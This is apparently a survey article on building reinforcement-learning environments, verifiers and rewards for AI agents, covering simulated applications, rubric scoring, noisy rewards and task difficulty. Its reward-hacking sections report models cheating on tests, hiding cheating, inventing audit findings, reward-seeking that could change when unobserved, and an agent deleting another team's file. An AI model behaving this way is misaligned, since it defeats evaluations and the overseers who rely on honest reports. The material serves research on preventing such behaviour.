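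If the reward is the share of checks passed, an agent that does nothing scores one third because it makes no unwanted changes. An all-or-nothing reward avoids this but gives no credit for a nearly correct attempt.

A program resets the application by replacing the database file with the original. Sixteen simultaneous attempts need 16 copies of the file, which is small enough that copying it takes almost no time or storage.

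### Hand-built and generated copies

Data vendors build some replicas by hand. Turing's *TimeGrid*, a calendar website with day, week and month views, comes with 31 tasks and their verifiers. Scale AI's *Calendr* also lets users share calendars with different permissions. Engineers can match a commercial product closely this way, but they have to rebuild every feature, so hand-built collections tend to be small. τ²-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, covers only an airline, a shop and a telephone company.

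Language models can write simulated applications much more cheaply. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the names of 100 popular websites and used it to generate 1,000 applications with ten tasks each. For each application, GPT-5 wrote the tasks first, then a database with the tables they required, then sample records and tools. The average application has 129 records and 35 tools, and cost about 57 cents in model fees.

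Other teams started from existing tasks or tool descriptions. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) took public collections of agent tasks and used a model to infer the application behind each one, as one might infer a shop from "cancel my order". This produced 191 applications and about 7,000 tasks. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (Fang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) started with descriptions of more than 30,000 software tools. Its system, AgentScaler, grouped tools with similar inputs into more than 1,000 domains and built a database for each. To create a task, it ran a chain of compatible tools and wrote a request that the chain would fulfil.

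*ProgAgent* (Li, He and colleagues, October 2026) presents only 215 tasks, but each is built at four database sizes. The instruction and tools stay the same while the average database grows from 99 to 711 kilobytes. With ordinary tool calls and eight attempts per task, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 95 per cent of the tasks at least once at the smallest size, but only 42 per cent at the largest.

Some software doesn't need to be simulated. In *ScaleCUA* (July 2026), Lv, Liu and colleagues ran the real desktop programs from OSWorld in containers and generated only the tasks. This works for programs that a developer can install, but not for services that run on another company's servers.

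A developer can also simulate an application without writing its code by having a language model generate each response to the agent. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which language models predicted the next state of simple text worlds with about 99 per cent accuracy. At that rate, if errors are independent, a 50-step attempt would have about a 61 per cent chance of containing no errors. A single error could restore a customer record that the agent had deleted.

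Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same tasks and tools. When GPT-5 wrote the tools' replies, training lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score on BFCL, a test of calling software tools, from 53.8 to 52.5 per cent. When real code produced them, training raised the score to 65.9 per cent. The gap was much smaller for a 14-billion-parameter model, which scored 67.7 per cent with GPT-5's replies and 70.2 per cent with real code.

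### Checking what the generators produce

Generated applications usually contain bugs. Wang and colleagues ran each component and sent any error message back to GPT-5 for up to five rounds of repair. This catches crashes but not wrong behaviour. When two other models inspected 100 of the applications, one found bugs in 74 per cent and the other in 83 per cent. Most of the bugs involved unusual inputs or operations that broke the database's rules, and they made only 11.5 to 14 per cent of the tasks impossible.

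Song and colleagues also tested how the applications behaved. One model, which couldn't see the code, made 100 calls to each application, including invalid ones such as deleting a file that didn't exist. A second model read the code and checked what each call had changed. The team dropped any application that failed more than 15 per cent of these tests. Still, the two inspecting models judged 47 and 57 per cent of EnvScaler's tasks impossible. Wang and colleagues ran that comparison against a rival system, but the result is plausible because a task can lack a record it needs even when every tool works correctly.

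A reference solution is better evidence that a task is possible. For ProgAgent, Li and colleagues accepted a task only if a reference solution earned the full reward using the agent's own tools. A separate agent then checked that the instruction, data and verifier matched. Fang and colleagues filtered attempts rather than tasks, keeping those that left the database in the expected state. When a task changed nothing in the database, they required the exact sequence of tool calls.

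For ScaleCUA, one model proposed each task and its verifier, a second reviewed both, and a third tried the task in the running program. This produced more than 24,000 tasks, of which nearly 3,000 were good enough for RL. In a sample of attempts, human experts agreed with 82.5 per cent of the verifiers' verdicts, so roughly one reward in six may be wrong.

### Gains on other tests

The table shows one result for each system, with the size of the trained model in brackets.

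| System | Used for training | Test | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentScaler, Fang and colleagues | Filtered attempts from 1,000+ domains | ACEBench in Chinese (30 billion) | 74.2% to 81.5% |
| EnvScaler, Song and colleagues | 191 applications | BFCL, multi-turn part (8 billion) | 28.9% to 41.9% |
| Agent World Model, Wang and colleagues | 526 of the 1,000 applications | BFCL, all parts (8 billion) | 53.8% to 65.9% |
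| ProgAgent, Li and colleagues | 215 tasks at four sizes | MCP-Atlas (14 billion) | 12.4% to 45.6% |
| ScaleCUA, Lv and colleagues | Nearly 3,000 desktop tasks | OSWorld (9 billion) | 41.8% to 68.7% |

ScaleCUA's gain is large, but the team generated its training tasks for the same applications that OSWorld tests. The result shows that an agent can learn particular programs from generated tasks, but it doesn't show that the agent can then use unfamiliar ones.

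EnvScaler's gain depends on how researchers measure it. When Wang and colleagues ran the multi-turn part of BFCL with their own set-up, the untrained model scored 43.9 per cent, and EnvScaler's model and theirs both scored 45.0. Their model's improvement came almost entirely from simpler questions. Its score rose from 53.6 to 80.3 per cent on the BFCL tasks that needed the fewest tool calls, but only from 43.9 to 45.0 on those that needed the most.

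Li and colleagues found similar limits on MCPMark, a test that includes work with files, web pages and databases. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on Agent World Model scored 3.0 per cent, no better than its base model, and EnvScaler's scored 5.9 per cent. ProgAgent's own model of that size reached 18.3 per cent, but it also acted differently, writing short programs that called several tools and kept the results in variables, which stopped long tool replies from filling its context.

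To separate these effects, Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the same tasks with ordinary tool calls. It scored 29.7 per cent on MCP-Atlas, while the model trained to write programs scored 41.6 per cent even when it had to use ordinary calls. How an agent practises can therefore matter as much as how many applications it practises on.

Some evidence suggests that agents learn general skills from these applications. Song and colleagues trained one model on the half of their applications most similar to BFCL's and another on the least similar half. The two scored about the same, and both clearly beat the untrained model.

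### What the copies leave out

Li and colleagues surveyed agent environments and found well-established ways to check whether an environment is correct, but little research on measuring its fidelity, or how closely it behaves like what it copies.

Generated applications often lack functions that real ones have. Agent World Model creates a database table only if one of the application's ten tasks needs it, and assumes the agent has already logged in. A real sales system has hundreds of fields and menus that are irrelevant to any one request, and an agent needs to be able to ignore them.

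Invented data is also too tidy. Real customer lists contain duplicates, misspelt names and phone numbers typed into the address field. *Agent-World* addressed this by filling its databases with material from the web. Its 14-billion-parameter model scored 15.6 per cent on MCPMark, compared with 4.2 per cent for the model from Agent World Model, although the two systems differ in other ways.

Agents do not learn to decline impossible requests if every task in their training data can be completed. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on data with no tasks that called for a refusal, and its score for recognising when no available tool fitted the request fell from 76.4 to 70.8 per cent. Fine-tuning on Song and colleagues' data, which also had no tasks with a missing tool, did not improve performance on such tasks.

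Requests in training are often clearer than real ones. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a test that Turing ran in Calendar Gym. Agents succeeded about 90 per cent of the time when requests gave each calendar's exact identifier, but only about 40 per cent when the same tasks described the calendars in ordinary language. In the customer-records example, a user might similarly ask for "the dentist in Hull" instead of "customer 102".

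Simulated users tend to be patient, consistent and willing to explain, and simulated tools rarely fail. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their applications have no delays, network problems or realistic errors. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding such problems to training helps. Some simulated users were vague, changed their minds or added irrelevant details. Some tool replies were errors, and others were cut short, misleading or padded.

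Chen and colleagues began with clean attempts, then gradually added noise to at most half of the attempts at each task. They increased the noise only when the agent did almost as well with it as without it. The table shows average success over six kinds of customer-service and booking task for a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 19.3% |
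| RL without noise | 22.1% | 28.6% |
| RL with gradual noise | 25.9% | 29.9% |

Noise in training helped most on the noisy test, but it also helped slightly on the clean one. Some of the same researchers had built the noisy test, which, like the training, divides noise into user and tool problems, so part of the gain may come from practising similar faults. Too much noise made training less effective. When every training attempt was noisy, the model scored 13.3 per cent on the food-delivery part of the noisy test, compared with 16.0 per cent after RL without noise and 11.8 per cent for the untrained model.

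### Shared interfaces

Each environment used to need its own code to connect to a training system. Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) describes OpenEnv as an open-source framework from Meta and Hugging Face. OpenEnv gives environments a common set of commands. The training system calls reset() to start an attempt, step() to send an action and state() to inspect the current state. Each environment runs in a container. Some also provide their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to tools, so agents can use the same tools outside training.

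OpenEnv has a public hub where developers share environments, and the start-up Prime Intellect runs a similar one called the Environments Hub. The hubs make it easier to find an environment and try it with a different model or training program.

An environment with a common interface can still be unrealistic or return incorrect scores. The developer of our customer-records application would still have to write code that restores every record when the training system calls reset(). The Agentic AI Foundation describes a project that trained a model to paint watercolours with code. When the scoring program was unavailable or an image took too long to render, the environment returned a reward of zero, as if the painting were bad. The interface worked as intended, but the model was learning from these failures until the project's developer excluded those attempts.

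### Work across applications and days

Much office work involves several programs. *The Tool Decathlon* is a benchmark with 32 applications and 604 tools. In one example, an agent monitors a company's database for anomalies and writes reports according to an operating manual. Such work is difficult for agents even in real software. ScaleCUA's best model solved 48.1 per cent of OSWorld's multi-application tasks, compared with 71 to 90 per cent in the other categories.

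A simulation of office work needs records that agree across all its applications. If a customer has an open deal in the sales system, its emails should be in the mailbox, its next meeting in the calendar and its last invoice in the accounts. Five applications form ten pairs that might share records, and ten applications form 45. A reset must return every application to the same point in time.

Work that lasts several days also involves other people, whose actions depend on what the agent has done. Suppose the agent sends a quote to a customer, Harbour Dental, on Monday, and the customer asks for a discount on Wednesday. The simulation can skip the two days of waiting, but if the agent quoted the wrong price, the customer's reply has to change. Recordings of a real week and the documents that vendors commission for invented companies can't provide the new reply, because they contain only one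 version of events. A language model can write it, but each reply must be consistent with everything already in the mailbox, the calendar and the sales system.

Checking the final result is also harder, because a good negotiation can end at several different prices. Attempts become long as well. ScaleCUA stops each attempt after 50 turns, and its agent needed 47 just to download and apply a new desktop theme.

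## Verifiers and rewards

Training strengthens whatever the verifier rewards, so an agent can only learn what its verifier can detect. A database query can check a customer record, but judging a negotiation takes a more flexible verifier, which usually costs more and makes more mistakes.

### Six kinds of verifier

| Verifier | What it can judge | Cost per attempt | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
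| Exact answer | A number, a word or a choice from a list | Almost nothing | Rejects a correct answer in another form |
| Unit tests | How code behaves in the cases tested | Seconds or minutes of computer time | Miss untested faults, or demand one particular solution |
| Final-state check | Files or records the agent leaves behind | A query or a file comparison | Rejects other acceptable results and misses unlisted damage |
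| Rubric scored by a model | Open-ended work, one criterion at a time | About 0.01 to 13 cents | Misreads a criterion, or ignores what the rubric omits |
| Learned reward model | General qualities such as helpfulness or tone | One reading by a model | Favours features that merely accompany good answers, such as length |
| Human judgement | Anything a competent person can recognise | About $109 for professional work | Experts disagree or share a mistake |

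The rubric costs come from *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), which measured the cost of grading answers to medical questions with various models. The human cost assumes a rate of $60 an hour and 109 minutes per answer, the average time experts needed to assess a GDPval answer.

A full reinforcement learning run in the same study produces about 96,000 attempts. Grading them all would cost about $43 with the open model Gemma 4 26B, $12,800 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $10 million with human experts. Developers therefore use people mainly to write and check automatic verifiers.

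A learned reward model is one way to get more use out of human judgements. People choose between pairs of answers, and the model learns to predict their choices so that it can score new answers. Nobody has to write down what makes an answer good, but the model may learn irrelevant patterns. Earlier research that Plesner and colleagues summarise found that weighted checklists worked better as rewards.

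Even exact answers can be graded incorrectly. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of 1/e² − 1/6 and (6 − e²)/(6e²), which are equal, but a program that compares them as text will treat them as different. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, but a model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time.

### From a rubric to a reward

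The table scores two answers to the shopkeeper who wants to leave a lease early. A negative weight penalises a fault.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the clause on early exit | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| States the notice period | +3 | Yes | No |
| Suggests terms to offer the landlord | +2 | No | No |
| Cites a law that doesn't exist | −4 | Yes | No |

HealthBench, a test of medical advice, adds up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets and divides by the total of the positive weights:

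r = (sum of the weights met) / (sum of the positive weights)

Answer A receives a reward of (5 + 3 − 4)/10 = 0.4 and answer B receives 5/10 = 0.5, so training favours B. If the verifier misses the invented law, A's reward rises to 0.8 and training favours A. The algorithm compares attempts at the same task, so an error that raises every answer's reward by the same amount has no effect. Errors do the most harm when they change the order of the answers.

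Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues tested how good the verifier has to be. They used rubrics to train a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters on 3,600 medical, 269 financial or 225 legal tasks, with one of 12 models as the verifier. Three expensive frontier models then scored the trained models on other tasks. On average, training with Gemma 4 26B as the verifier produced 95 per cent of the improvement achieved with the best verifier, and its grading cost 98.8 per cent less than the frontier models'. On the full test sets, it produced 99 per cent of that improvement in medicine, 94 per cent in finance and 87 per cent in law.

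A verifier's agreement with the frontier models only roughly predicted how well a model trained with that verifier would perform. GPT-oss-20B agreed with the frontier models more often than Grok 4.20 did, but the model trained with it scored 0.37 on medical tasks, compared with 0.46 for the model trained with Grok and 0.45 for the one trained with Gemma. Qwen3 8B agreed with the frontier models about as often as Gemma did on the hard tasks, but when it graded its own attempts, it ended up worse than before training.

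These results are encouraging for fields without exact answers, but models did nearly all the judging. Two people checked 50 of the frontier models' medical verdicts and found no errors. The team, most of whom work at the data vendor Handshake AI, did not test whether training had taught the model to exploit its verifiers. A model that had learned to write answers AI judges generally favor could score well here without giving better advice.

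### False acceptance and false rejection

False acceptance means rewarding a wrong attempt, and false rejection means refusing a correct one. Suppose that 5 per cent of a model's attempts are correct, and that the verifier accepts 90 per cent of correct attempts and 2 per cent of wrong ones. Of 1,000 attempts, 50 are correct, and the verifier accepts 45 of them. It also accepts 19 of the 950 wrong attempts. About 30 per cent of the 64 attempts it rewards are therefore wrong.

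The next table changes one figure at a time.

| Case | Rewarded attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|
| Original example | 30% |
| The verifier accepts every correct attempt | 28% |
| It accepts 1% of wrong attempts instead of 2% | 17% |
| Half of all attempts are correct instead of 5% | 2% |

As with synthetic data, even a low rate of false acceptance does a lot of damage when success is rare, because wrong attempts far outnumber correct ones, here by 19 to 1. Eliminating false rejection adds only five correct attempts.

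Training on small groups of attempts can make this worse. If the model tries each task eight times, about 41 per cent of the groups contain a rewarded attempt. In a quarter of those groups, every rewarded attempt is wrong, so every success the model learns from is false.

Rejecting correct answers at random mostly wastes compute, but a verifier that always rejects one valid approach trains the model to avoid it.

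### How often coding tests are wrong

OpenAI's audit of difficult tasks in SWE-bench Verified shows how false rejection arises. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks had tests that required a particular implementation. Another 18.8 per cent had tests for features that the instruction did not mention. In one case, a pull request had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, but the instruction described only one. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

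OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and software engineers found 249 in a separate review. The engineers' most common complaint was that tests were too weak, a problem they found in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent in the first review. More capable reviewers may therefore find still more tests that accept wrong solutions.

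The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If only 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of the 80.3 came from broken tasks. Weak tests probably passed some incomplete solutions, and a model may also guess an unstated requirement or remember it from training. On SWE-bench Verified, every frontier model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks.

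*SWE-Bench+* (2024) found that in about a third of the passing fixes it examined, the bug report or its comments already contained the solution. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found fixes that passed all the developers' tests but were wrong. Faulty extra changes accounted for 36.4 per cent of the fixes that were certainly wrong, which suggests that testing only the reported bug isn't enough.

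### Training with noisy rewards

A verifier that makes many mistakes can still train a model if its mistakes are random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show mathematically that the outcome depends on

J = (share of correct attempts accepted) − (share of wrong attempts accepted)

In the example above, J is 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88. If J is above zero, correct attempts earn more than wrong ones on average and gradually replace them, so the verifier's errors slow learning without changing the result. If J is below zero, training makes the model worse. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model that wrote Python code showed the same change at zero.

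RL can succeed even though 30 per cent of the rewarded attempts are wrong, because the algorithm also learns from the 931 wrong attempts that the verifier rejected. Supervised fine-tuning on the accepted attempts leaves those rejected attempts out, and it trains the model to imitate the 19 wrong accepted attempts as closely as the 45 correct ones.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye measured the effect of noise by deliberately reversing test results. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and tested it on 90 others. It scored 0.487 before training and 0.890 after training with correct results. Reversing all the results for up to 20 per cent of the groups lowered the score by less than 0.01. Reversing 30 per cent lowered it by 0.02, and reversing 40 per cent or more lowered it much further. These estimates are quite uncertain, and the true loss at 20 per cent could be as much as 0.029.

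Reversing a whole group is a fairly mild form of noise. It reverses the direction of the group's push on the model but not its strength, so if a share p of groups is reversed, the average push is 1 − 2p times its normal strength. With 20 per cent of groups reversed, 60 per cent of the push remains, and with 50 per cent reversed, none does. The final score was 0.883 when the team reversed a tenth of the groups and 0.852 when they reversed a tenth of the individual test results.

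The team also replaced the tests with models that predicted whether the code would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with the real tests. Each verifier had only one training run, and the two differed in more than their error rates. Still, this setup is closer to real training than the artificial noise was, because real verifiers tend to repeat their mistakes. The artificial noise changed each time the model being trained saw a problem, so there was no consistent mistake to exploit.

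The result about J can fail when the verifier's mistakes are consistent. Suppose the 2 per cent of wrong attempts that our verifier accepts all use the same shortcut, and it accepts that shortcut every time. The shortcut is then always rewarded, while a correct solution is rewarded only 90 per cent of the time. Training will strengthen the shortcut more than the real skill, even though J starts at 0.88.

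### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is getting a high reward without doing what the task was meant to require. A system can do this without intending to cheat. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an early example in 2016, in which a boat in a racing game went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, language models trained in four deliberately flawed settings often learned to exploit the flaws without being instructed to.

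Agents have more ways than a game-playing program to earn a reward without doing the task as intended. An agent might look up a published answer, interfere with the scoring, or meet the letter of a request while defeating its purpose. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks. When not warned against cheating, the models passed 41.5 per cent of attempts but solved only 26.1 per cent legitimately, so 37 per cent of the passes were false acceptances. If these had been training tasks, the verifier would have rewarded all of those false passes.

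Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. In its results, averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that freed up disk space by deleting a file another team was still using.

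These rates can't show why the models differ, because Gray Swan tested finished models that vary in their training tasks, verifiers, safety training and size. Two Google models are nearly 55 points apart. The Decoder reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute attributes much of the variation in its own cheating tests to how developers train their models, including alignment training. This doesn't establish how much of the variation comes from faulty verifiers.

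### How builders prevent it

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training task. One founder said checking for it takes "many many iterations". Builders combine several methods because each catches different errors.

Builders test their tasks with reference solutions. This can show that a verifier wrongly rejects the reference, but not that it rejects other correct solutions, so a solution from someone who hasn't seen the reference is a better check. Wu and colleagues also told the model that wrote their tasks not to test for requirements missing from the instruction.

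Testing a verifier on attempts that should fail reveals false acceptances. The simplest such attempt does nothing. *SWE-ABS* describes a more demanding method for coding tasks. A program first finds the parts of the code that a fix affects but the tests never run, and adds tests for them. Models then write plausible but wrong fixes that pass, and the system adds tests to reject them. The new tests must still accept correct fixes that differ from the original, or they would replace false acceptances with false rejections.

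Builders also hide some checks from the agent. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes removing the test files that would have revealed its artificial bugs. A hidden check is fair only if a careful reader could infer it from the instruction; otherwise, it is another test for an unstated feature.

Repeated trials with a strong model can expose loopholes before training starts, but rare ones are easy to miss. If a shortcut appears in 1 per cent of attempts, 64 attempts have a 47 per cent chance of including it, and about 300 are needed for a 95 per cent chance. Training produces many more attempts and makes any rewarded shortcut more common, so builders have to keep checking for loopholes during training.

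A copied answer can look the same as an honest one, so proper checking requires reading the trajectories. Asking the model isn't enough, because the UK's AISI found that models did not consistently admit attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Warnings also help only partly. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest warning reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more when warned.

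Developers can have another model read the trajectories and penalise any cheating it detects, but the agent may then learn to cheat in ways this monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. This also prevented some cheating that the monitor had missed, though they tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

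For open-ended work, comparing two attempts can be safer than scoring each one alone. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. When a judge scored each investigation separately, the model learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Having the judge compare two investigations was more robust. Rosu and Wang also had to include models without hidden behaviour in the training to keep false alarms rare. The trained model scored 72.7 for the quality of its investigations, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

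### What imperfect rewards may teach

A model may also learn to work out what its verifier rewards and act accordingly, which researchers call reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking. The boat was reward hacking, but it wasn't reward-seeking because it had no concept of a reward. A model that considers cheating but does honest work because it expects the verifier to notice is reward-seeking, even though it isn't reward hacking. Its behaviour looks fine, but it might change if the model thought nobody was checking.

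Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and the developer preferred another, while the other set reversed these preferences. If the model follows the grader, the two copies will write code in different styles. The grader gap is the difference in how often they use a given style. For example, if one copy uses the style in 80 per cent of its programs and the other in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points.

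The team applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one RL run without safety training. Later versions followed the grader more, but their choices between other authorities, such as users and the developer, showed no similar trend. In tests where honesty meant failing a task, the late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, the team measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

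The trend may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3 before and after RL and did not find the effect. The o3 result also doesn't show that faulty verifiers caused the effect, since even a perfect verifier could teach a model to care about being graded.

The variety of training tasks may also affect which traits spread during RL. The mathematical framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, December 2026) predicts that, for the same compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. A trick for one spreadsheet program helps only in that program, whereas working out what the verifier rewards can help in any environment. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model. If the prediction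 holds for large models, developers face a trade-off, because varied environments also seem to improve agents' skills the most.

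## Task difficulty and the reuse of trajectories

A model may learn nothing from a task that is too easy or too hard for it, even if the task has a clear instruction and a reliable verifier. Developers therefore match tasks to the model's current ability and replace them as it improves. They also save good trajectories, which they can use as examples to train other models.

### Learning from a group of attempts

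Many developers train agents with an RL algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). As in the pivot table example, it subtracts the group's average from each reward, but it then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training pushes the model towards the actions in an attempt or away from them. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, give the formula:

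advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In the pivot table task, three of eight attempts succeeded. The standard deviation is therefore 0.484, which gives each success an advantage of +1.29 and each failure −0.77. If only one of the eight had succeeded, its advantage would be +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

When all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the top of the fraction is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so training programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then 0, and the model learns nothing from the eight attempts the developer paid for.

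For a task with pass rate p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success and at least one failure is 1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n.

| Pass rate | At least one success in 64 attempts | Mixed result in a group of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 27% | 4% |
| 3% | 86% | 22% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 57% |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 99% |
| 70% | Almost 100% | 94% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 57% |
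| 98% | Almost 100% | 15% |

Training programs often discard groups in which every attempt gets the same score, and run more until the batch is full. At a pass rate of 3 per cent, it takes about 37 attempts to get one useful group of eight.

### Sorting tasks by pass rate

Builders first estimate a task's difficulty with trial runs. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 per cent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that a model fails in every trial may be impossible or just hard. A model with a 0.5 per cent pass rate on a task would fail all of 64 trials 73 per cent of the time, so builders may ask a person to try the task before they discard it.

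Interviewees also wanted a spread of difficulty. One suggested mixing tasks that the model passes 0, 5 and 30 per cent of the time, because practice on the easier ones can help the model learn to pass the harder ones. This works best if the tasks require related skills. Once the pass rate reaches about 70 per cent, a developer might drop the task because the model has more left to learn from harder ones, even though a group of eight attempts would still include both passes and failures 94 per cent of the time.

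For ScaleCUA, Lv and colleagues removed tasks with pass rates below 10 or above 90 per cent, then chose among the rest with this weight:

w = exp(−(p − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.25²))

A task with an estimated pass rate of 50 per cent has a weight of 1, and one at 10 or 90 per cent has a weight of 0.28. After each round, the system updates the estimate to 0.8 times its old value plus 0.2 times the latest pass rate. It fills a fifth of each batch at random so that neglected tasks can be selected again. Removing this selection method lowered the agent's OSWorld score from 68.7 to 63.7 per cent.

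A task's wording can also cause a low pass rate. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of one coding task with the same code, reference solution and tests. The model never passed the version that did not say whether an interval includes its endpoints. It passed 50 per cent of the time when the task defined the interval precisely, and every time when a much shorter version named the faulty function and the error message.

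The agent framework also affects how difficult a task appears. The same untrained model with 4 billion parameters solved 8.3 per cent of SWE-bench Verified in an elaborate framework and 37.2 per cent in a simpler one. About 96 per cent of attempts in the elaborate framework reached the turn limit. A builder who used those attempts to sort tasks would have rejected many that the model could learn from.

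### Replacing tasks as the model improves

If training raises a task's pass rate from 50 to 98 per cent, the share of useful groups falls from 99 to 15 per cent. A weaker model could still learn from the task, but the developer of the improved model needs new tasks.

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small reasoning model that had trained on about 136,000 problems until it stopped improving. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average score on six benchmarks by only 0.49 points. Training on the team's 400 new environments instead raised it by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours.

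Each of these environments is a program that generates problems, such as lists of numbers to sort, and checks the answers. In the sorting example, the difficulty level sets the length of the list. Training starts at level 0, and whenever the model solves at least 90 per cent of the problems at the current highest level, the program adds a harder one. It eventually drops the easiest levels, so the model keeps practising near its limit.

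To test whether the adjustment itself helps, the team trained models on 256 environments with a fixed difficulty range of 0 to 20. That range included every level the adaptive runs had reached, but these models did worse than the adaptive ones, presumably because many problems were too hard or too easy.

RLVE also did better than DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems that took roughly $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to build. With the same starting model and number of training steps, RLVE gained about 2 points more on average across the six benchmarks. These included coding and logic, which put a purely mathematical dataset at a disadvantage, and the two were about level on the AIME mathematics competition. The team wrote RLVE's 400 environments by hand, which took substantial effort, after finding that language models struggled to write them reliably. The models in both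 comparisons had only 1.5 billion parameters.

Office tasks have no obvious setting for difficulty, as sorting problems do. ScaleCUA adjusts difficulty by creating new tasks from the agent's attempts. When the agent fails, the system finds the first step that went wrong and splits the task into easier ones. When the agent succeeds, the system joins similar tasks into a harder one. Adding these tasks raised the OSWorld score from 64.6 to 68.7 per cent. *SENTINEL* (2026) uses a similar approach for agents that call software tools.

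FrogNano generates new coding tasks for each version of the model. A language model writes a task's instruction, solution and tests for a real repository, and the current agent attempts the task. If the agent passes too often or too rarely, the system revises the task. Kim and colleagues aimed for a pass rate of 50 per cent in the first four rounds. Five rounds of about 300 tasks raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 39.4 per cent to 61.5 per cent, with scores of 49.1, 53.1, 56.7 and 59.1 per cent after the first four.

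Training on about 300 real tasks of suitable difficulty gave a score of 48.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. The fair comparison is with the 49.1 per cent reached after the first round of training on generated tasks, so generated tasks were about as good as real ones. The team also used SWE-bench Verified to decide when to start a new round, which may slightly inflate the final score.

The first attempt at a fifth round brought weaker gains, so the team switched to a stronger task-writing model and harder tasks. Bug fixes fell from 85.2 per cent of the tasks in the first round to 40.7 per cent, as the model wrote more requests for new features, reorganised code and faster programs. A developer at the frontier may have no stronger model to switch to.

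### Turning attempts into training examples

Most trajectories come from a stronger model or from the successful attempts in an RL run. Experts also record or check demonstrations, and some companies collect their users' work.

Imitation needs only one good attempt at a task, whereas RL needs several attempts with different scores. According to Barber and Denain, fine-tuning is therefore more practical when good attempts are easy to produce but a reliable verifier is hard to build. One founder said that developers behind the leaders often prefer fine-tuning because large-scale RL is hard to run. Developers also use successful attempts in mid-training, as Alibaba did with 500,000 coding trajectories.

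The simplest filter selects attempts only by their outcome. *SETA* (2026) describes 1,488 attempts by Kimi-K2.5 at command-line tasks, of which the team kept the 1,112 that earned a full reward. But a successful attempt can contain bad steps, such as deleting a file by mistake and then restoring it, and a model that imitates the attempt learns those steps too.

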